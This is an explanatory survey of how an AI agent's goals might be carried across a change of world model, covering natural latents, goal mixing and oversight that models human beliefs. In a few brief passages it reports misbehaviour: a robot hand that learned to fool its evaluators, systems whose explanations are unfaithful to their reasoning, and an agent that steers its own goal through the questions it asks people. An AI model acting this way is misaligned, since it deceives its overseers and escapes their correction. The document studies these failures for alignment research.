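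Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when a concept is guaranteed to survive a change of model. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything that connects the two parts, so that once we know its value, observing one part tells us nothing more about the other. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, exactly when each part of the world on its own determines Alice's variable.

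If each part determines Alice's variable, its value is information that the two parts share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use a complete description of either part as his variable. Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so each part must determine it.

Temperature approximately meets these conditions. In a gas at equilibrium in a container, we can estimate the temperature from any reasonably large region, and regions far apart have little else in common. Anyone who correctly explains the connection between two such regions must therefore use a variable from which we can work out the temperature.

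The theorem also holds approximately, with limits on the error. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two results usually agree, but they can differ if the coin is nearly fair. Given all the flips in one batch, the remaining uncertainty about the other batch's result averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

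The function computes the old concept from the new one, so an agent can compose its goal with the function, as it does with φ or Δ. The guarantee also covers theories nobody has thought of yet, provided they meet the conditions. However, the old and new models must agree about the two parts of the world in question. The two corridor models don't, because they predict different views after three moves right. The theorem therefore covers concepts in the areas where the old theory was right, and an agent whose goal depends on a false prediction needs another method.

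Someone also has to find the variables. In *Towards building blocks of ontologies*, Daniel C points out that the activity of a single neuron in a neural network doesn't reveal what it represents. That depends on how the network computes the activity and how later parts use it. But a description of the whole network would be far too detailed, so researchers need a summary that keeps only the relations that matter.

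### Whether the old goal should survive

All these methods try to stay faithful to the old goal, which may not be desirable. On the AXRP podcast, Armstrong gave the example of the American Declaration of Independence, which states that all men are created equal. A map that preserved the original use of those words would not have led to votes for women. Yet Armstrong sees that change as a fairly direct extension of the Declaration, and a successful one. He concedes that calling an extension successful is itself a value judgement, which people must also extend to new situations.

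*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed statement of values will eventually fit badly, because an AI system helps to create situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later systems can produce clear explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers. The original training doesn't separate honest explanations from fluent inventions, because nobody had drawn that distinction. On this view, retraining on new data is not enough, because "transparency" now covers two different concepts.

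This is a strong argument against letting an agent pursue a translated goal without further checks, but a weaker one against translating the goal at all. People who want to revise a goal still benefit from knowing what the old one implies in the new model, and where it implies nothing.

An agent can combine several interpretations instead of relying on one. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the candidate goals, so that each further gain on one goal counts for less. Suppose an agent can divide 10 units of effort between reputation and integrity, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. If it maximises the weighted sum, it puts all 10 units into reputation. If it maximises the weighted sum of logarithms, it puts 6 into reputation and 4 into integrity.

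Filan objected that candidates can be exact opposites. Someone's wish for a high bank balance could mean that they will always want one, or that they will want a low balance once the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length. After that point, no compromise satisfies both interpretations. Armstrong replied that we should ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour suggests one, and described the mixture as a placeholder. His reply doesn't cover the swap of payers and payees, which can reverse a goal but is no more complicated than the correct translation, so the agent has to find out which translation is correct before it mixes the candidates.

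The programmers could also state the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, as AIXI's is. But an agent that wants to see the right end of the corridor might be satisfied with a picture of it, which is the kind of proxy that de Blanc wanted to avoid. Armstrong is more hopeful that an agent could work out the intended goal from what it perceives. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the goal that fits its training best is to produce more videos. But he believes, though he hasn't proved it, that an AI with a good world model could easily find the next-best candidate, that actual people should be happy.

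When an old goal splinters, the remaining option is to ask people. Armstrong warns that a capable agent might predict their answers, and could then choose its own goal by choosing its questions. People may also misunderstand what they are judging. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought the hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball. They rewarded this, so the robot learned the wrong behaviour.

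*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes attributing the reward to what the evaluators believed had happened. In this theory, a person values certain features of events, such as a ball being held, and forms beliefs about those features from what they see. The AI has its own, usually richer, set of features. It can represent the person's values if a single linear map correctly turns its features into the person's, both for what actually happens and for what the person believes. Lang and Forré show that these models of human belief form a category whose maps run in the opposite direction to the translation of features.

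The person's feedback may still fit several goals. In one example, a hand moves around a grid of four squares, one of which contains a button, and the person sees the grid only from below. The AI knows that the person rewards only attempts to press the button. The feedback is enough to determine the goal only if the AI also assumes that the person doesn't care how the grid is rotated or reflected. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of large AI models as the richer set, but they leave the experiments to others.

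*Constituting What Counts*, a 2026 conference paper, draws on the philosophers Husserl and Heidegger to argue that people and AI systems each build their own picture of the world. It recommends creating a place where the two pictures can meet, instead of trying to teach the AI a single correct ontology. This resembles Spivak and Kent's common ground. An agent that worked this way would have to keep asking about its goal as both its model and its makers' concepts changed.
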